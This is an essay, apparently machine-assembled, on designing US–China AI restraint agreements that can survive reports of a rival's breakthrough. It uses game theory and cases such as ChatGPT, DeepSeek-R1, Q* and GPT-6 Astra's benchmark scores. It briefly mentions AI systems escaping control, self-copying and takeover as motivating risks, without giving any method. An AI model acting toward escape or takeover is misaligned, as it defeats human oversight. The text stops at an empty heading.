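# Designing AI restraint agreements to withstand news of a rival's breakthrough

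## What an AI restraint agreement is and how breakthrough news can end it

A restraint agreement is a commitment by rival states or companies to pause, slow or limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. It may be a treaty with inspectors and penalties, or just matching public promises. Those who accept the limits are participants, and any other state, company or group is an outsider. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises supporters' argument that a slower pace would lessen several problems: AI systems that escape control, governments with too little time to make policy, mass job loss, and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

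Such an agreement can fail because one participant cheats, or because one hears that the other has cheated or has got ahead without cheating. Breakthrough news is any report, true or false, that a rival has made, or is close to making, a decisive advance in AI.

The most important advance here is self-improving AI, which does enough of the work of AI research to speed up its own development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn of a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. Within months or a few years, this could lead to superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A rival's six-month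 lead is a minor problem at an ordinary pace of progress, but if the rival's AI keeps speeding up its research, others may never catch up.

### The main proposals, and where restraint stands in late 2026

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), roughly a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a signatory would have five days to answer an inquiry, could ask for short-notice inspections of the other side, and would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

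*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China ban rapid research loops driven by AI, make frontier research public and let other companies and countries catch up, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country can also destroy the other's newer data centres, so a breakdown of the deal would return both to roughly the computing power they had before it.

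In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety propose whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Choussat and Khoja argue that this needs no new technology, only the will to do it.

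No binding agreement of any of these kinds exists as of October 2026, but support for one has grown. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message, as Choussat and Khoja report. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supporting coordination on speed within the industry and between countries. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which the Associated Press (September 2026) described as a promise to "self-police". Washington and Beijing have a newly announced channel for AI incidents, but so far no limit on what either may build.

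Even the people who design these agreements expect them to be fragile. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This is a striking admission but a weak measurement, because it comes secondhand from a critic and combines total collapse with serious damage. (The estimated chance that anything like Plan A happens at all is 3 to 15 percent in Friedman's account and 5 to 20 percent in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A.) In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, calls a breakdown of the deal the biggest risk of moving too slowly and points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely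 lasted two years.

If an agreement collapses, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a broadly sympathetic reader, estimates how much faster AI research could then move. Plan A holds back software while the stock of AI chips keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway research loop about five times faster. The loop would therefore be about 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040, so a process that would have taken a year before the deal might take two weeks or a day, respectively. One commenter objects that some experiments need a week however many chips are available. That is a fair reason to doubt the one-day figure, but it does less to rebut the general point that a collapse becomes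 more dangerous as chips accumulate. Kokotajlo accepts that point in the interview, and it is why Plan A has each side able to destroy the other's new data centres.

### Why each rival wants restraint and fears being alone in it

The following example will recur. Two countries have agreed to pause frontier AI development. In month 12 of the pause, one government receives a report that a laboratory in the other country has a system that improves itself with little human help. The government must decide whether to keep its own laboratories idle without knowing whether the report is true, whether the other government knows of the work, or whether the work breaks the agreement.

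Game theory has two simple models of this position, and they lead to different recommendations. In the tables below, the first number is the payoff to government A and the second is the payoff to government B. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

The prisoner's dilemma describes rivals who each like winning the race better than a shared pause:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
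|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stayed restrained. Reassuring news doesn't help, because A still gains by racing when it is certain that B will stay restrained.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. It describes rivals who like a shared pause best of all, but who would hate to be the only one pausing:

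| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's choice now depends on p, the probability it assigns to B keeping its limits. Restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to A. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice as long as p is above one half. A government that puts p at 0.8 stays in the agreement, because restraint is worth 3.4 and racing 2.8. If the month-12 report lowers p to 0.4, the same government leaves, because racing is now worth 2.4 and restraint 2.2. It leaves even if nothing has happened in the other country, and even though it still likes the shared pause best.

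Making the news easier to check can help an agreement survive, since better information can push p back up. Reducing the harm A would suffer if the news were true can also help. If A could catch up quickly after being cheated, its payoff from restraining alone might be, say, 1.5 instead of 1. The threshold for p would then fall from one half to one third, and a government whose p is 0.4 would stay in the agreement.

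Which of the two games describes AI depends on what governments believe about the technology. MIRI describes something close to a stag hunt, in which nobody gains from building superhuman machines that go rogue, but AI has real benefits and states do not want to fall behind. Choussat and Khoja also stress that the worst dangers would hit both countries, whoever builds the system. Friedman thinks this leaves out the harder problem, because a common danger does not settle who ends up ahead. A deal that lets China catch up is hard to win support for in Washington, and Beijing would see one that preserves the American lead as containment. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence, and to profit from having it first, is in the prisoner's dilemma even if its diplomats talk about shared risk.

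Governments can also move from one payoff table to the other. If the month-12 report adds that the new system is obedient and safe, it lowers p and also weakens the fear that made racing alone look foolish. *Dry tinder* raises a slower version of the same worry. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction works only while both countries believe that a fast research loop could end in an AI takeover, and a future president may not believe it. Enforcement has the opposite effect. If inspectors and penalties reduce the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival by more than one point, that payoff falls from 4 to below 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The agreement then has a chance, though it also becomes sensitive to rumour.

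### From an event to an action

A breakthrough ends an agreement only through a series of steps: something happens in a laboratory, someone reports it, and a government comes to believe the report, decides what to do, and acts. Each step can go wrong separately, and each feature of an agreement affects only some of the steps.

Limits on training and research, enforced by inspectors, make a forbidden advance less likely within the participating countries. Sanctions, offers of membership and controls on chips make an advance less likely elsewhere. Routine monitoring and protected channels for whistleblowers affect how early news of an advance reaches governments and how reliable it is. Without them, governments depend on spies, leaks and boasts.

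Most of an agreement's safeguards apply after a government hears of a rival's breakthrough and before it decides whether to believe the report. The worried government can question its rival through an incident channel, a standing line on which governments warn and question each other. It can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice. A neutral technical body, an expert organisation that neither rival controls, can test the claim and report the result, and rules of evidence fix in advance how much proof justifies which response. The details of these provisions matter. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections by unanimous consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so on a plain reading a suspected country could veto the inspection of its own laboratory.

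A government that believes the report still has to choose how to respond. A consultation period requires participants to talk for a fixed time before any of them changes its conduct, and a standstill keeps the limits in force during that time. The breakthrough exception is the clause that frees a participant because a rival has advanced, and who controls it determines whether the worried government can decide for itself that the exception applies. Finally, a graduated response gives the government an alternative to leaving, which is to take reversible countermeasures that the participants agreed on beforehand.

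All of these steps take time, and they are useful only if they finish while a response to cheating can still work. A long consultation can calm a false alarm, but the delay could be ruinous if the alarm is real.

### Four kinds of report

Suppose first that the month-12 report is true and the laboratory has broken the limits. The agreement then has to produce a response strong enough to stop the work or cancel its advantage, because a government that stays calm and merely keeps its own promises will lose. It helps if inspectors can measure the violation, as they can with a training run above a FLOP threshold, which is fairly clear-cut. MIRI's draft also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and it is easier to dispute whether a project fits that description.

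A report of a breakthrough can also be true without anyone having cheated. Plan A includes an example, quoted in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In 2031, a Chinese company gets early results in continual learning, the ability of a model to pick up new skills while in use. Because research is public, the whole world notices. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique objects that this is bargaining by brute force with better information, when an agreement is supposed to supply a procedure. One of the plan's defenders replies that the team debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency plus muddling through would still be better than the present situation. That may be so,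 but transparency guarantees frequent breakthrough news, so a deal that relies on it needs a better way to settle the resulting disputes than direct bargaining between presidents.

Progress by outsiders is a different problem because no participant is at fault, so sanctioning participants will not help. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

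A false report is dangerous because a government may act on it. If the worried government restarts its laboratories in month 12, the other country will soon receive accurate news of a rival's breakthrough. Some of the proposed safeguards make such an error more harmful. Plan A's exposed data centres are meant to deter cheating, but Friedman argues that they could also tempt a government to strike, or to destroy them in haste, during a false alarm.

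The last kind of report is one that nobody can judge yet, and nearly every report looks like this at first to the government that receives it. The critique of Plan A compares the situation with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect missiles after launch and each side knows that the other can see them. With AI, the equivalent of radar is a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing.

Sarah Kreps, in a paper summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that much of the danger lies in this long period of ambiguity before human-level AI arrives, when rivals can easily miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable by ending the ambiguity sooner. Her argument counts against any pause that merely prolongs the ambiguity. It is much weaker against one that lets each side inspect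 the other's laboratories, since inspection can reduce the ambiguity without anyone building the system. But inspection takes time, and *Dry tinder* warns that late in Plan A, with a hundred or ten thousand times more computing power installed, even a few days of deliberation could be fatal.

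## What happened to safety commitments after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

There is no binding restraint agreement to study, so the closest evidence of how one would fare comes from weaker promises, mostly made by companies to governments or the public, and from two releases by rivals that surprised the industry. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025.

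The releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 both made competitors hurry, but hurrying breaks a commitment only if someone had promised to go slowly or to do something that takes time, such as testing. Judging how the releases affected safety commitments therefore means comparing what companies and governments had promised before each one with what they did about those promises afterwards.

### Google's response to ChatGPT, and the pause letter

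Before ChatGPT, AI companies' safety commitments were mostly rules they had set for themselves. At Google, groups of employees reviewed new AI products to check that the technology was fair and ethical. Google had no agreement with any other company or government about this procedure, so it could change it on its own.

ChatGPT put pressure on Google within weeks of its release. In December 2022 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held several meetings with executives about the chatbot, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. The two had spent little time at the company since 2019. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products, according to another passage from the report in NextDraft's *Search and Destroy*. The newspaper had also seen a company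 presentation that described a fast-track approval process called the "Green Lane", ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and an intention to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI.

Google's plan to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept is the clearest case in either episode of a rival's release loosening a safety practice. The plan came soon after ChatGPT's release, the report names the chatbot as the cause, and the presentation covered acceptable risk as well as schedules. But this is evidence only of a plan, and it does not establish which checks Google later shortened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models grew more powerful, which was a new commitment of a sort, though an easy one for the company that was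 ahead.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) cites Musk's call for a moratorium as a sign of how different the debate was in 2023.

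The letter's failure is weaker evidence about the strength of agreements than it may seem, because no developer had agreed to anything. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but did not name anyone to verify it, so a laboratory willing to stop had no more reason than before to expect that the others would. In the stag hunt described earlier, the letter left p, the probability that the rival also restrains itself, roughly unchanged.

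### The White House commitments of 2023

Four months after the letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed that internal and external testers would attack models before major public releases to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The tests were to cover biological and cyber risks and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also agreed to guard the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and to publish safety reports on significant new models, but none of them promised to pause or slow down.

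Rapid progress in AI helped bring about these promises. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, said officials had moved quickly because the technology was moving "farther and faster than anything we've seen before", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. He called the commitments a bridge to where the country needed to go, and their text says the companies intend to keep them until regulation covers substantially the same issues. Officials conceded that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported at the time that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

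The July commitments that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. If one company leapt ahead and a competitor rushed out a model to catch up, the commitments would not have required the competitor to test or report on that model as long as it remained a little weaker than the leader's. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published when eight more companies joined in September, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which would include the catch-up model. If a pause used the July wording, the worried country's laboratories in the month-12 example would face fewer restrictions as soon as the other country pulled ahead.

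President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on how well they kept their promises, based on what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, and Apple, which joined in 2024, scored 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

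These figures measure disclosure, so they probably understate compliance. A company may guard its weights well but prefer not to explain how. The evidence also stops three weeks before R1 appeared, so R1's release can't explain any gaps in compliance found here.

### What companies and governments had promised before R1

By January 2025, AI companies had made further safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Britain and South Korea announced jointly. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to decide in advance what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. This commitment is closer to a restraint agreement than anything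 in the White House text, and it has no exception for a rival's progress.

It left the companies a lot of freedom. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and their approaches could "evolve" as long as they explained the change in public updates. A company worried about a rival could therefore raise its threshold, publish its reasons, and still comply.

Chinese developers had made promises too. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers later made a similar set of voluntary commitments. In Peru in November 2024, the US and Chinese governments reached an understanding that they would keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

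DeepSeek (2025) then announced R1, which it said matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and published the model's weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially. A week later, on 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Meyer (2025) in Fortune. They fell partly because DeepSeek had reported a very low training cost, which others dispute.

### The repeal of Biden's order and the Paris summit

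Trump revoked Biden's executive order, America's main compulsory AI safety measure, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The release did not cause the repeal, because Trump had already committed to it. He began signalling it on the campaign trail soon after Biden signed the order in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican platform, which Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* dates to July 2024, explicitly pledged repeal, and TIME quotes its complaint that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas". Shepardson (2025), in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, also connects the repeal to the platform. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presented a second order, issued on 23 January, as the fulfilment of a promise.

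R1 came too late to cause the withdrawal, but it did affect how Trump defended it. On 27 January he told Republican lawmakers in Florida that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, as DW reports. In the same speech he said the previous week's order freed AI companies to concentrate on competing, according to *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'* in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. The news presumably also made it harder to argue for restoring the withdrawn order.

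A more general fear of China had appeared much earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, complaining in the summer of 2024 that America would "hamstring" itself with regulation "while China lights up on this". His argument did not depend on any particular breakthrough. An agreement could likewise lose support gradually, through years of complaints that the other side must be cheating or gaining, and a procedure for checking specific reports would do little to prevent that.

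The repeal also removed less than people might have thought from the headlines, because much of Biden's order had told agencies to study AI and write recommendations, and they had already done so. The important loss was the requirement that developers share test results with the government. Outsiders know little about how those confidential exchanges worked, so it is hard to judge how much losing the requirement reduced safety.

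Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the next summit in the series. More than 60 governments, including China's, signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) describes his speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

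There is little evidence that R1 led the US and Britain to refuse to sign the Paris declaration. Vance had ties to Silicon Valley figures who were campaigning against AI regulation well before R1. The British government said it refused because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to Newsday (2025). China signed, having declined to sign the Seoul declaration the year before, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out. The Paris declaration also contained no limits on AI development, so refusing to sign it did not release any country from such limits.

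### Which company promises survived R1

Signatories to the Seoul commitments had to publish their safety frameworks, the documents that define their thresholds and responses, by the Paris summit. The summit opened three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. This timing happened to make the deadline a good test, because a company that wanted to abandon its promise could use R1 as an excuse.

Most did not use it. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 11 companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that had published policies at about the time of the summit. Several policies, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and a draft from xAI, came out in the preceding days. The number of signatories had also grown from 16 to 20, and the UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025.

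The other nine signatories had published no framework for severe risks, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no such framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). R1 is a poor explanation for this, because these companies had also published no framework in the eight months before its release.

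Publishing a framework is also a fairly easy way to comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave them low scores and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Such commitments will survive almost any shock, because outsiders can't show that a company has broken them. Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do without them.

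On 4 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, Google dropped the pledge in its 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The executives who announced the change cited global competition for leadership in AI. The timing makes it plausible that R1 influenced the decision, but the executives did not name DeepSeek, and companies had been becoming more open to military work for some time.

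On the evening of 27 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and added that "we will pull up some releases", in a post that The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* reproduces. Altman himself attributed the change to R1. But OpenAI had never promised to release models on particular dates, and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled before R1 was public. An earlier release matters for safety mainly if the company shortens testing to achieve it.

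In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). If they were right, OpenAI was hardly keeping Altman's 2023 promise to accept less risk with each more powerful model.

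TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the shorter tests to competition, particularly from open-weight developers like DeepSeek, while City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* names Google, Meta and xAI instead. City AM compares the shorter tests with the six months of testing GPT-4 had in 2023, so the reduction could have happened at any point in the two years between. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI had already shortened some safety testing before R1. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week.

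Shorter testing did not clearly break a promise either, because the White House and Seoul commitments both require tests before release but do not specify how long testing must last.

The same looseness applied to documentation that spring. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in late March 2025 and published a brief safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither company blamed DeepSeek. The White House commitments called for reports on significant new models but set no deadline and did not cover models below the frontier. By an ordinary reading of the promise, Google was late because people were already using the model, but it could still claim to have complied.

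Europe continued to develop its AI rules throughout this period. The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* notes that the code's second draft, from December 2024, already required companies to adopt a safety and security framework and make it available to the EU's AI Office. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Drafting began before R1's release and finished after it, which suggests that a legal timetable protects a commitment better than goodwill does. However, Europe also had no leading position in AI for DeepSeek to threaten.

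### Mythos and the return to talks in May 2026

A more powerful model can also make rivals more willing to talk. In May 2026, shortly before Trump's state visit to China, officials told the Los Angeles Times that Washington and Beijing had been quietly discussing whether to revive talks on an emergency channel for AI. The officials attributed this to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a new Anthropic model. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and health systems. Anthropic had held it back from general release.

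Earlier talks had gone badly. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally viewed any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He still urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found little interest. He told the newspaper that this had changed in "the past few weeks".

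The causal evidence is stronger here than for the repeal or for Paris, because the officials themselves cited Mythos and the change came soon after it. Still, the governments were resuming a conversation that had begun in 2023, and the summit also gave them an occasion to do so. Just before the visit, it was unclear whether they would announce anything, and a senior American official said the form of any channel was still undecided.

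R1 and Mythos differed in ways that could explain the different reactions. R1 showed Americans that a rival had nearly caught up, which made racing seem more urgent. Mythos showed both governments a danger to their own banks and ministries, whoever had built it. It also came from the country that was ahead. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A government in the lead risks less by negotiating, while one that has fallen behind has an obvious interest in slowing development. Because Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, competitors also had less need to rush out their own.

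With one case of each kind, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most. Some people also remained unconvinced after Mythos. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race. Talks also demand less of a government than restraint does. In May 2026, neither government had to stop any training runs to meet the other, whereas the government in the month-12 example has idle laboratories and a report that its rival's are active.

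### Protective features of each commitment

In the table, consultation means a duty to talk to the other parties before changing course. Verification means a check by someone other than the party that made the promise, and a cost for leaving means a penalty or loss beyond bad publicity.

| Commitment | Consultation | Verification | Cost for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal product reviews, before ChatGPT | None outside the company | None | None |
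| Pause letter, March 2023 (no developer accepted it) | None | Requested, but with no verifier named | None |
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | None | Outside testers, but no auditor of the promises | None |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | None; a president could revoke it alone | Developers had to give test results to the government | Legal compulsion for companies, nothing for a president |
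| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None; companies explain changes publicly | None required; companies describe any role for outsiders | None |
| US–China understanding on nuclear command, November 2024 | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | None required before leaving | The AI Office can see each company's framework | The AI Act still binds a company that leaves |

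## Rumoured and overstated breakthroughs

The government in the month-12 example will probably hear of its rival's advance the way the public has heard of earlier ones, through a leak, a company announcement or a news story with unnamed sources. The reported advance may never have happened, or may matter much less than people think. A real result may be credited to the wrong party, for instance to an AI system when people did the decisive work. And a government that has fallen for false alarms before may dismiss a real advance as hype.

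### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later. Almost immediately, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) offered an explanation for the dismissal, citing two unnamed people who said several researchers had written to the board beforehand to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity.

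The technical claim was much more modest. Fortune (2023) reported that the project, called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), could pass basic mathematics tests. Some staff thought it might be a breakthrough towards AI that can match people on unfamiliar tasks, because doing mathematics suggested it could reason, whereas ChatGPT mostly predicted likely text.

Little of this was certain. OpenAI acknowledged the project in an internal email after Reuters asked about it, Fortune reports. But Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one about such a breakthrough. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development. So Q* probably did not cause the dismissal. Hetzner (2023) had reported that possibility in *OpenAI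 staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* the morning after the Reuters story.

The story also produced what looks like a fabrication: an anonymous document, supposedly leaked from OpenAI, claiming that the system had broken a standard form of encryption. Nobody has authenticated it.

Q* was a real project, and it proved important. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had been renamed Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. OpenAI said the new type of model solved 83 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o.

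A restrained rival would have struggled to form a sound view of Q* at any stage. On day 1 it would have feared that OpenAI had something close to human-level AI. By day 30 it would have known that a project existed, since Altman had called the story an "unfortunate leak", but it would also have had contradictory accounts of the letter. Day 180 fell in May 2024, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which showed no sign of the rumoured advance, and the rival would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that Q* had been hype. OpenAI released o1-preview less than four months later, which would have surprised a government that had stopped watching on day 180. A government that restarted its laboratories on day 1 would have been reacting to a product that was still almost ten months away.

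### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published the famous cost figure of $5.576 million in December 2024, in its technical report on V3, the model it later used to make R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the hours of chip time used in V3's final training run, about 2.788 million, by an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour.

The same report stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later work on R1. Yet when markets panicked on 27 January 2025, many people took $5.6 million to be what DeepSeek had spent to catch up with OpenAI. They then compared this cost of training one model with the billions that American companies were investing in data centres to train and run many models.

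Better estimates appeared within days. The research firm SemiAnalysis, working from outside the company, estimated DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that V3 was roughly in line with the falling cost of AI. He ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip export controls, so he had reasons to play V3 down. But he was comparing one training run with another, and that comparison put DeepSeek's advantage at several-fold rather than several hundredfold.

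The cost claim was true, but its significance was exaggerated, and the correction can mislead too. The final run seems to have been cheap, and its cost is the relevant figure for anyone who already has the method and access to chips. A government that heard "it really cost $1.6 billion" might still conclude that cheap training was a myth. MIRI's proposed limit on training runs is about a quarter of the computing used for R1, so a run at that limit would cost roughly $1.5 million at DeepSeek's prices.

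### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, an AI system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of the games.

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter,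 Astra scored 96.7 percent even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none.

The higher score spread alongside the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated this comparison without a caveat. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, was still enormous. The correct figure was available on launch day, when Buntz (2026) reported both the 62.7 percent and the higher score in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

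Both scores are informative, so it would be a mistake to treat 62.7 percent as the true score and dismiss 99.9 percent as marketing. Before the launch, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated its models' abilities. The Standard harness is better for measuring how far one model has improved on another. But a government worried about what its rival can do should care more about the adapter score, since the rival will use the best software it has.

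Neither score shows that Astra can improve itself. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It says it is still exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement. It called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it artificial general intelligence.

Some of OpenAI's other figures changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. An analyst who copied the page while it showed 2 percent would have reported about half the rate. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, so the change may not have been deliberate.

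### Who discovered the enzymes?

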